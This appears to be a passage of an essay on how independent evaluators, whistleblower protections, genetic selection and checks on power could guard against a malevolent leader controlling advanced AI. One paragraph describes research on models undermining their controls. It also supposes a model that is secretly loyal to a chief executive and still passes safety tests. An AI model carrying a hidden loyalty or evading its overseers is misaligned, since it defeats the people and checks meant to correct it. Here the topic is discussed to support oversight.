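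Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

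Anthropic's arrangement has limits too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust. But METR was free to disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but argues that they may already have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds.

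Money can also make evaluators less independent. The Chinese news article *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. But according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic does pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and admits that pooled or government funding would be better.

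An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

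All these evaluations could miss a malevolent leader, because they mostly test whether AI misbehaves on its own. Apollo, for example, is studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. A model that was secretly loyal to a company's chief executive might pass such tests. An engineer who had received a strange order would be a better source, so the limits on talking to employees matter more than they might seem to.

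### Whistleblowers

If AI does most of the work on an illegal plan, only a few people may know about it, so it matters more that each of them feels able to speak up. If ten people knew and each decided independently whether to expose the plan, raising each person's chance of doing so from 0.5% to 10% would lower the chance that the plan stays secret from 95% to 35%.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed 17% of them. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers could often claim part of the money the government recovered, but only 14% in other industries. Rewards therefore seem to help, although it isn't clear who would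 pay a reward for exposing a secretly loyal AI.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to managers who can investigate. But it defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties and enormous damage from particular causes, so an attempt to make a model loyal to one person might not qualify. The law also doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among the parties employees can report to.

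That gap matters because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing, as Von Arx told NPR. A company has to be able to punish people who leak dangerous secrets, but if it alone decides what counts as a leak, employees may stay silent about things evaluators need to know. This problem would be smaller if employees had a clear legal right to talk to approved evaluators, who would also have to protect the secrets.

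### Genetic selection

Althaus and Baumann also discuss preventing extreme dark traits before birth. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can already choose among embryos, and in principle they could avoid those with very high genetic scores for dark traits, such as the top 1%. Althaus and Baumann argue that if people start using genetic enhancement, especially to create extremely intelligent children, selecting against malevolence would be important, but they don't advocate enhancement itself.

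They warn that a government could label rebelliousness "antisocial" and breed a more obedient population. They also think that shifting people's personalities by more than one or two standard deviations could do more harm than good, and that campaigning publicly for such selection would be premature.

Current genetic scores explain at most a few per cent of the variation in antisocial behaviour. If a score explained 2%, rejecting the top-scoring 1% of embryos would screen out only about one in 40 of the people who would have been in the top 1% for antisocial behaviour. Nearly all the rejected embryos would have become people without extreme dark traits. A child born in 2027 would be too young to hold power for decades, and by then others may have settled who controls powerful AI.

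The ethical case against genetic selection is strong even if the scores improve. Selection could stigmatise people who have the unwanted genes but have never hurt anyone. Governments have abused such ideas before. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, many against their will, because officials considered them unfit to have children.

### Limiting power or choosing better rulers

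The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that people should worry less about who ought to rule than about how to stop bad rulers from doing too much damage. His argument is especially persuasive for malevolence, because psychological tests are so inaccurate and limits on power don't require anyone to label a leader a psychopath. These limits also protect people from a leader who becomes selfish in office, or who is merely careless or mistaken.

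But someone still has to run the institutions. Judges can take bribes, keyholders can conspire and evaluators can ignore problems. James Madison, who helped design the American system of checks and balances, wanted both wise rulers and precautions to keep them honest.

Under rough assumptions, keeping the checks on the head of the leading AI project independent of him is more useful than screening him, although doing both is better still. Suppose there is a 2% chance that he is malevolent and a 20% chance that the checks on him fail. The chance of both is 0.4%. If he appoints the people who run the checks, the checks might fail 80% of the time, which raises the chance of both to 1.6%. Screening candidates by asking people who know them might lower the chance of a malevolent head from 2% to 1.4%, but that would only reduce the 1.6% to about 1.1%.

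The people who run the checks need good character too, but less depends on each of them. A judge or keyholder who can only block decisions can do much less harm than a ruler who can give any order, and it is easier to find several people fit to block decisions than one person fit for absolute power. These checks don't help in a country whose ruler appoints everyone who could stop him. If that country took the lead in AI, the main remaining check would be other countries that could still resist it.
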